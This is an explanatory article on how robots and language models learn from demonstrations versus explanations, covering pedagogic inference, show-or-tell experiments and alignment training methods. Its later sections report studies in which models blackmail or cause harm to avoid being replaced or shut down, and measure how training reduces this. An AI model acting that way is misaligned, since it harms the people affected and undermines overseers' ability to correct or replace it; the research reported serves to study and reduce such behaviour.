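Nearly all the benefit came from the human's teaching rather than from the robot's assumption that it was being taught. The robot's other assumptions could matter more. A literal robot that expected the human to make random mistakes succeeded only 75% of the time with a human who taught.

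Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both robots on a screen. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pedagogic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot has to guess people's intentions. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots.

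A pedagogic learner can also go wrong with someone who is teaching, if the two assume different conventions. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Fisac and colleagues point out that "blue means red and red means blue" is a consistent convention, as long as both sides use it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

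### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, the source of the lawn example, asked which wrong assumption is safer. Call the literal human $H_0$, the literal robot $R_0$, the pedagogic human $H_1$ and the pedagogic robot $R_1$. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that a human and a robot share, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan make two assumptions:

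- Each robot gives a *best response* to the human it expects. No other robot would do better with $H_0$ than $R_0$ does, or better with $H_1$ than $R_1$ does.
- The pedagogic human gives an *improving response* to the literal robot. This person needn't teach perfectly, but must do at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.

They then prove that

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

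The proof takes three lines:

1. $U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0)$, because $H_1$ is an improving response to $R_0$.
3. $U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

In any task where the human and the robot share a payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the human isn't teaching never does worse than one that wrongly assumes the human is.

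The second line, that attempts to teach don't backfire on a literal learner, is the most open to doubt. They could backfire if, for example, the robot saw someone walking back and forth across the lawn to teach it and concluded that the person enjoyed the walking. They didn't backfire in the coloured-tile experiment, where an ordinary algorithm learned more from people who were showing than from people who weren't.

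In the park, we can score each robot by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. With even odds and no walk to watch, the score is $-1$. These are the average gains from one walk, in bits:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walker is teaching | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Walker is just walking | 0.21 | −0.01 |

A pedagogic robot that watches an ordinary walker ends up slightly worse off, on average, than if it hadn't watched at all. (If only the robot's best guess counted, the two robots would tie, because both guess "acceptable" after a grass walk and "not acceptable" after a pavement walk.)

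Despite the ranking, the literal robot isn't always the better choice. The pedagogic assumption gains 0.14 bits if the walker is teaching and loses 0.22 bits if not, so it does better on average when the chance that the walker is teaching is above about 61%. A robot whose owner has just said "watch me" might reasonably put the chance that high.

### A test with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on routes people had taken across the coloured tiles. Some people were just doing the task, while others were showing a partner which colours were safe. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were.

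The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who *were* trying to teach. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did do better, so the problem was that real teachers don't behave like the model.

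One reason is that not all people asked to teach do so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two ways of acting, following the pedagogic model at each step with probability $p$. The single value that best fitted the whole group was 0.5. Even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some things that people do. In simulations where everyone had a $p$ of 0.5, the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate. Accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had a $p$ fitted to a real participant,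 so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

Even at 90%, though, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot performs better when they do. The choice of model may partly explain the result. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had picked its settings in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* because the simulated routes resembled people's. A pedagogic robot with other settings might have done better.

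### Why better predictions can mean worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a model in which people switch between teaching and not teaching. This model predicted people's behaviour much more accurately, but the robot did no better.

They explain how this can happen with a small example, which we can set in the park. Suppose there are three routes: across the lawn, along its edge, and on the pavement. The robot watches three people who don't mind grass and six who do. Two models agree that someone who doesn't mind grass crosses the lawn two-thirds of the time and takes the edge otherwise, but they disagree about the people who do mind:

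| Route | People who don't mind grass | People who mind | Model A, for people who mind | Model B, for people who mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Along the edge | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| On the pavement | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and the nine walks are four times as probable under A as under B. Now the robot has to work backwards from the route to the preference, starting from even odds. Only the edge is ambiguous. Model A gives each preference a probability of 1/2 there, while model B gives 1/3 to "doesn't mind" and 2/3 to "minds". One of the three people on the edge doesn't mind grass and two do, so the probabilities that the models assign to the true preferences multiply to

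$$\text{A: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125 \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 0.148$$

Model B predicts behaviour worse but infers preferences better.

The example depends on the robot starting from even odds, which are wrong for this group because twice as many people mind grass as don't. Model B's mistake happens to compensate for this. If the robot started from the correct odds of 2 to 1, model A would also reach 0.148 and model B would fall to 0.128. The same compensation can't have happened with the tiles, because every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions, so even odds were correct.

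There is a more ordinary reason why a model that predicts behaviour better may not infer preferences better. Its predictive accuracy is measured on everything people do, including choices that don't depend on their preferences, such as which way they turn when two routes are equally good. The model can improve a great deal on those choices and still be wrong about the few steps that reveal what the person wants. Developers who want to know how well a learner infers preferences should therefore test it on people whose preferences they know, rather than rely on how well it predicts behaviour.

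### Evidence in favour of the pedagogic learner

People don't seem to suffer much from wrongly assuming that someone is teaching them. The observers in the coloured-tile experiment did slightly better when Ho and colleagues told them they were watching a lesson, and the researchers found no sign that this benefit depended on whether the demonstrator was really teaching. If people learned like Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, being told this falsely should have made them do worse.

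However, being told that they were watching a lesson may have made people slightly overconfident. It improved their accuracy much less than watching someone who really had been teaching, but raised their confidence by about as much (3.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3).

Some artificial learners have also done well when researchers trained both the teacher and the learner. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are already together, and the teacher wants to show that the blue block belongs next to the green one. If it moves the blue block to the other two, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put blue near green or near red. A better teacher moves the green block away from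 the red one and next to the blue one.

They trained such a teacher by rewarding it whenever it could work out its own goal from its own movements. It showed the same thing for two different goals in 9% of ambiguous situations, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. They trained the "pragmatic" learner with a similar reward. The table multiplies how often each learner identified the teacher's goal by how often it could reach the goals itself:

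| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic teacher, "pragmatic" learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations, the "pragmatic" learner with an ordinary teacher did better than the literal learner with a pedagogic one. Milli and Dragan use "pragmatic" differently, so this result only appears to reverse their ranking. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learner has no model of the teacher, so it doesn't assume that it is being taught. It practises acting in ways that make its own goals clear, and uses its own policy to interpret what the teacher does. It can't become overconfident by misjudging the teacher's intentions, and the teacher tells it whether each guess is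 right.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2023), in *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language*, found a similar benefit in training speed. For learners given only demonstrations, their efficiency measure rose from 28.8 to 35.7 when both sides had this extra training. Neither experiment involved human teachers.

### When the teacher's intention is unknown

A practitioner can often avoid the problem by telling people how the learner will interpret them. Milli and Dragan suggest working to make robots easier to teach rather than more pedagogic. In the park, a literal robot gains 0.21 bits from an ordinary walk and 0.51 from a walk meant as a lesson, so the owner more than doubles what it learns by choosing to teach. Switching to a pedagogic robot would add only another 0.14 bits. A simple learner may also be easier to teach, because the teacher can more easily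 predict what it will conclude.

If nobody can talk to the teacher, a literal learner is the safer default, but the learner can also allow for both possibilities. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the walker is teaching. It averages the two sets of probabilities before applying Bayes' rule, and after a pavement walk it gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.24. Here is how it compares:

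| Average gain in bits | Walker is just walking | Walker is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Robot that allows for both | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Pedagogic robot | −0.01 | 0.65 |

A robot that allows for both possibilities, that it is being taught and that it isn't, loses little in either case. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018), ten students and researchers tried to steer a system towards a target word, and earned noticeably more reward when the system used a mixture of teacher models than when it assumed a naive teacher. But Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot gained nothing from a mixture, so the advantage isn't guaranteed with real people.

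Brown and Niekum let developers adjust by hand how strongly their learner assumes that it is being taught. For each candidate reward function, the learner compares the demonstrations it received with those a perfect teacher would have chosen to teach that reward. The less informative the actual demonstrations are by comparison, the less probability it assigns to the candidate. A parameter sets the weight of this comparison, and developers can lower it when they doubt that anyone is teaching.

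The learner can also try to infer the teacher's intention from the demonstrations. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that starts out unsure about both the reward function and whether the person means to inform. On the coloured tiles, the observer's probability that a person meant to inform was significantly higher for people who were showing the task than for people who were just doing it. One trip across the park gives much weaker evidence. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the walker is teaching, a walk over the grass raises it to 0.62 and a walk on the pavement lowers it to 0.43, so the robot would still do better to ask.

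## When showing works better than telling, and when it does not

Telling the robot to keep off the grass works if it can distinguish grass from moss or artificial turf. If it can't, its owner may do better to walk round the lawn and let it watch.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared showing with telling by having pairs of people play an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth 1 point or −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each kind of object was worth.

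### Simple and complicated rules

There were eight kinds of object, because each was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The researchers used rules of three complexities, which score 1, 4 and 6 on a published scale of logical complexity:

| Complexity | Example: which objects are good | How much telling multiplies the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue ones | 1.2 |
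| 4 | Pink solid ones and blue hollow ones | 2.3 |
| 6 | Blue ones except solid triangles, and also pink solid squares | 3.6 |

The last column comes from a statistical model that Sumers and colleagues fitted to the answers of the 208 pairs who finished. The figures are rough because the model assumes that the advantage of words grows steadily with complexity. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 would raise accuracy from 60% to about 78%. Learners did worse on harder rules with both methods, but the drop was larger with demonstrations.

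Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer rules simpler than the true one. For instance, if the teacher collects mostly triangles, the learner may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. When the true rules were equally complex, the rules inferred from demonstrations averaged about half a point lower on the complexity scale than those inferred from messages. This evidence is weak ($p = 0.045$), and some teachers may have deliberately taught a simpler rule that was good enough to score well.

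The harm done by simplifying depends on the rule. A learner who concludes that blue is good and pink is bad will be right about six of the eight kinds of object under the hardest rule in the table, but only four under the middle rule, which is no better than guessing.

### Hiding the features from the teacher

In a second experiment, completed by 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or filling. This greatly reduced how much learners understood from messages, but not from demonstrations. With a rule of complexity 4, telling worked well only if the teacher could see the features. Even with the simplest rule, pairs whose teachers wrote messages without seeing the features scored fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations.

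These teachers had to refer to particular objects, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". The learner then knows which two objects to avoid in that round, but still has to work out what they have in common. In principle a teacher could send enough of these messages for the learner to work this out, and one did list the value of every object in every round. Most didn't, although they wrote more than the teachers who could see the features. A follow-up experiment in which the positions of objects were easier to describe gave the same result.

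Demonstrations still worked when teachers couldn't see the features, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing why they are good. In this experiment, 75% of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest possible score, and that share didn't differ significantly between teachers who could see the features and those who couldn't. So most of these teachers did not take deliberate detours like those Ho and colleagues saw when people showed which tiles were safe. Teachers had only eight seconds, which left little time for detours. The experiment therefore compares words mainly with ordinary good play, and someone more skilled at demonstrating might narrow the gap between telling and showing.

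With the harder rule, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. When teachers used words, they and their learners agreed about how hard it was. A teacher who demonstrates may therefore not realise that the learner is struggling.

### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had already found the same weakness in telling, using a similar game with 164 pairs. Circles were worth points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while the colour determined how many points were at stake. Some teachers saw the learner's screen as well as the values, and others saw only the values. These were the average final scores:

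| | Teacher also sees the learner's screen | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 100 | 59 |
| Showing | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes did not raise the average score.

Telling and showing did equally well in this game when the teacher could see everything, whereas telling had a clear lead in the later one. The difference may lie in what the researchers measured. A learner with roughly the right idea could get a good final score in this game, but the later study asked about every kind of object. The two groups here scored 100 and 98 but had learned different things, which an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss. When Sumers and colleagues used the learners' choices to estimate what they valued, they found that those who had watched demonstrations were more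 likely to have learned the general rule that circles are good. Only learners who had received messages from a teacher who could see the colours gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. Many of those teachers mentioned the best objects immediately but didn't say that triangles were worthless until later, if at all.

All these rules were easy to put into words, and the teachers couldn't combine words with demonstrations or answer questions. Dancers, musicians and surgeons have large technical vocabularies and still teach by demonstration, so the results probably don't apply to physical skills.

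### Saying what to do or what matters

A teacher who uses words can give an *instruction*, which names an action ("Wash that knife"), or a *description*, which gives information about the reward function ("Raw chicken must not touch other food"). *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) works out when each is better.

In their example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and plain mushrooms stay as they are. The tourist will visit $H$ patches, each with three different mushrooms, and pick one from each. The guide can see only the first patch and can send only one message, $u$. Its average value per patch is

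$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is what the tourist can expect to earn in the first patch after hearing the message, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average for a patch that the guide can't see. The number $H$ is the *horizon*. It measures how far ahead the guide should look, which depends on how long the tourist will have to manage alone.

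Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). A tourist who hears an instruction follows it if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the tourist takes whatever now seems best and breaks ties at random. The average points per patch are then:

| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
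|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The message about green mushrooms doesn't help in the first patch, which has none, but it is worth an average of 1.29 points in each later patch. The instruction is worth only 0.25 there, because two-thirds of patches have no spotted red mushroom. If the guide could give a new instruction at every patch, the horizon would always be 1 and instructions would be best throughout. Instructions are also more useful when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because one fact about colour or spots is then less likely to identify the best one.

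Sumers and colleagues tested this on 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from a menu. Each tourist was going to visit one, two or four patches. People preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, as the model predicts.

The researchers then used the 2,772 messages to compare several learners. A literal learner took each message at face value. The others were pedagogic, and asked which reward weights $w$ would have led a helpful guide to choose that message in that situation $s$. The guide's horizon affects the answer, so one learner inferred it together with the weights:

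$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about the patch in view, so this learner generalises from it cautiously. A description suggests that the guide was looking further ahead. The table shows what the learners earned in an average patch, where always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. It also shows how many points they fell short of the best possible total over 25 picks when they started from the message and then learned from experience.

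| Learner | Points per patch | Points lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Milli and Dragan found that a learner gained nothing by assuming that real demonstrators were teaching. Here the assumption helped, but only for instructions, where the learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 points more per patch than the literal one. An instruction taken literally gives no information about other mushrooms, so a learner can gain a lot by asking why the guide gave it. A literal learner told to take plain green mushrooms will also keep taking them even after it finds out that spotted green ones are probably better.

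With descriptions, the same pedagogic learner earned 0.07 points less than the literal one. It assumed that the guide cared only about the tourist's earnings and so would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots were worth 2 points when they were worth 1. The learner allowed for this, but the people in the experiment nearly always told the truth.

### Teachers without a shared language

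Telling may work so well only because people already share a large vocabulary. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by using small neural networks that began without any language. These simulations are old by AI standards, but the question doesn't require the latest models.

In each game the teacher knew how many points every colour and shape was worth, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. One kind of teacher could send ten symbols from a set of 80 that had no meaning at first, and the other could send two examples of correct choices. Each teacher trained together with its student on 128,000 games, so the pair could develop its own code.

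With three colours and three shapes, examples worked better than symbols on sets of values that the teacher and student hadn't seen in training. With four or more of each, symbols worked better, and their advantage grew because the examples became less effective. When teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible sets of values, only students who received symbols did better than chance. The teachers using symbols sent only two different messages, so each message must have conveyed something general that applied to many sets of values, such as which colours tended to be good.

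This suggests that telling has an advantage on harder tasks even without an inherited vocabulary. But the networks had 128,000 games to invent one, and both sides could see the same colours and shapes. In the human experiments, the teachers who couldn't see the features had neither benefit.

### Using both

Sumers and colleagues suggested starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words, but they didn't test this. Recent work on robots mostly uses language to specify what matters instead, and demonstrations to show how much it matters.

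In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a mug of coffee. A language model read each instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and listed which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. Training penalised the learner if changing any of the other numbers changed its reward. This method needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that took the instruction as an ordinary input. The penalty also worked better than deleting the other numbers, because the language model sometimes left out one that mattered.

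Demonstrations can also clarify ambiguous instructions. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested possible meanings. The right meaning was among its suggestions 76.4% of the time. The test was fairly easy, because only one thing mattered in each case and there were three objects to choose from.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined words with physical corrections. A driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone may also move it into another lane, and a learner that sees only the steering may conclude that the driver prefers that lane. For the weight on each feature, their learner makes the change

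$$\text{change} = \frac{\sigma^2 \Delta + \mu}{1 + \lambda \sigma^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much the steering changed the feature, $\mu$ is a language model's estimate of the change the driver's words call for, and $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. With no uncertainty, the change is $\mu$, and with a lot of uncertainty it is close to $\Delta/\lambda$, which depends only on the steering. The number $\lambda$ is large for features that the driver's words don't concern, so their weights hardly change.

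In simulations, a version that used only the words for the update did about as well as the full one, because the simulated drivers said things like "avoid the obstacle". The language model still received information about what the steering had changed, and it did worse without it. With 15 non-expert drivers, the full version was significantly more accurate than either words or steering alone. Real drivers often said something indirect, such as "move to the right lane", when the point was to avoid a cone. The learner also coped with mistakes, such as when one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle and another said "coin" instead of "cone".

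*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses words to edit the list of features, then demonstrations to set their weights. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics, and drop an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. In simulated tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, this method scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is optimal, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features.

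Twelve people also tried the method and rated it significantly better than two alternatives at understanding their intent. But the researchers had assigned them preferences that the language model could easily guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The method fails when a preference is personal or surprising, and people most need to convey those preferences because the learner won't guess them.

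Language models may also process examples and instructions differently. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks as examples ("Japan", "Tokyo") or as instructions ("Map a country to its capital city"). For each format, they found the 20 attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that contributed most to the right answer. In the main models, only 4 to 7 of the 20 were the same for both formats. Activating the patterns from both formats usually helped more than activating either one. In some models, though, doubling the strength of a single pattern helped as much, so the second format didn't always add new information.

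### Choosing a method

Suppose an owner is teaching a kitchen robot that every dish can go in the dishwasher except glasses with a gold rim and unsealed wooden bowls. The robot first has to be able to recognise a gold rim, which the owner can check by asking it to pick out the glasses that have one. If it picks the wrong ones, the owner should demonstrate with several glasses, because explaining the rule again won't help.

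If the robot can recognise gold rims and unsealed wood, the owner should use words, because a robot that only watches may miss the rule's exceptions and learn "glasses by hand" or "everything in the machine". The owner also has to decide how general to be. "Wash that one by hand" is enough while the owner and robot are at the sink together. If the robot will be on its own for a month with dishes the owner hasn't thought of, it is better to say that heat and strong detergent damage gold and bare wood.

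When a mistake would be serious, it is worth both showing and telling. If the robot would misunderstand the words one time in ten and the demonstration one time in five, and these errors are independent, it will misunderstand both only one time in fifty. About a quarter of the time it will misunderstand just one. The words and the demonstration will then usually seem to conflict, which gives the robot a reason to ask. Using both doesn't protect against the owner's mistakes. An owner who wrongly believes that a bowl is sealed will say so and then put it in the machine, and the robot will see no conflict.

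## Demonstrations and explanations in the training of language models

Much like the owner of the kitchen robot, a developer who wants a language model to behave well can give it examples of good behaviour, explain in writing what makes that behaviour good, or do both.

### Fine-tuning as learning from demonstrations

Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train them on prompts paired with good responses. This stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, is a form of learning from demonstrations. The prompt and the response so far make up the state, the next token is the action, and the whole response is the trajectory. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the model's policy $\pi$ to reduce

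$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which makes each token of the response more likely.

This formula has no term for what the writer of the response wanted. But the model will also receive prompts that aren't in the examples, and many rules fit those examples.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on maths questions with worked solutions that put the final answer in a box. The researchers wanted it to box every final answer, but the examples fit "box the answers to maths questions" equally well. The model mostly didn't box its answers when people asked for gift ideas or technical instructions. When the researchers began each training response with a sentence saying that the final answer always goes in a box, the model boxed those answers too.

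The paper calls this sentence a reason, but the sentence only states the rule and doesn't say why anyone would want boxes. Stating the rule is enough for boxes, but it is harder to write a rule for honesty or good judgment that covers every case, so some developers have also tried explaining the reasons.

### Good behaviour with and without the reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in three tests. Each test places the model in a fictional scenario where it can protect itself or achieve its goal by doing something seriously unethical. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

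The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well in similar scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses after adding an instruction to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and act openly within society's rules. They deleted this instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation in the second. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

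| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios close to the tests was less reliable outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never failed the blackmail test, but it misbehaved in situations very different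 from the test far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice had to be good. Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

### Why the researchers deleted the instruction

If the instruction had stayed in the training prompts, the model might have learned to reason about ethics only when told to. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this effect to keep a model from learning an unwanted habit. Suppose the example responses are in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds an instruction to write in Spanish to the training prompts and removes it after training. The model then learns less of a general habit of writing in Spanish, even though the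 responses it trained on are the same.

A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a simple model of how this works. Training changes how often the model shows a trait when the instruction is present, and a fraction $k$ of that change carries over to when it is absent:

$$\text{change without the instruction} = k \times \text{change with it}$$

Suppose the model never writes Spanish unprompted but does so 90% of the time when told to. Training on Spanish responses with the instruction included can raise the prompted rate by only 10 points. If $k$ is 0.5, half of that gain carries over, and the model will then write Spanish unprompted 5% of the time. Training on the same responses without the instruction could have raised the unprompted rate to 100%.

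This resembles the fence around the lawn, because a Spanish response is poor evidence of a general rule if the prompt asked for Spanish. In the simple model, a neural network just has less to change and needn't reason like this.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer can teach a behaviour more strongly by pairing examples of it with a prompt that asks for the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to be ruthless preceded them.

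The method isn't very precise. In the first paper, the instruction about Spanish also changed how much the model learned to write in capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on writing about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Stories can include a character's reasons as well as their actions. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, which is an average over three tests for a finished model. Here the researchers started from a model that had only been pretrained, and afterwards trained it on a small amount of ordinary conversation.

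Models that remembered the constitution better also misbehaved less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had done more than memorise it. That is weak evidence, because models trained on more documents would probably do better at both. The researchers also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

The effects lasted through one kind of later training, reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues continued training four versions of a small Claude model this way, and the three that had trained on the documents kept their advantage. However, this training pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

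### Same examples, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the idea that demonstrations often fail because they leave open which principle the model should learn. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Write a *model spec*, which says how the model should behave and why.
2. After pretraining, train the model on a varied set of AI-written documents that discuss the spec. This is the *midtraining*.
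3. Fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour.

One experiment tested this idea with cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste. One copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. Both then trained on identical examples of the preferences. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents worked like a prior in Bayes' rule, affecting how each copy generalised from the same examples.

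Li and colleagues then used a spec about self-preservation. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They tested two larger models in scenarios where the model learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm. These are the rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
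| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The models needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to match this result without the documents. The advantage of using the documents didn't always last as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents.

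Li and colleagues tested whether it helps more to explain a rule or to spell it out in greater detail. They wrote two longer versions of a set of five rules, both the same length. One added the values behind each rule, and the other added subrules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

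### When the examples contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six small models. They point out that documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, they measured the trait $T$ with and without each kind of training and calculated

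$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

If a model takes pro-American positions 40% of the time with neither examples nor documents, 45% with examples, 60% with documents and 80% with both, the combination adds 15 points beyond the separate effects of examples and documents. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. So the effect is probably real, but it is small and unreliable in models of this size.

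The main experiments used an invented world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about AIs that maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The researchers tested both versions of a 110-billion-parameter model on cases where the charter and profit conflicted. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about maximising profit chose profit 92% of the time.

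Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit only 46% of the time.

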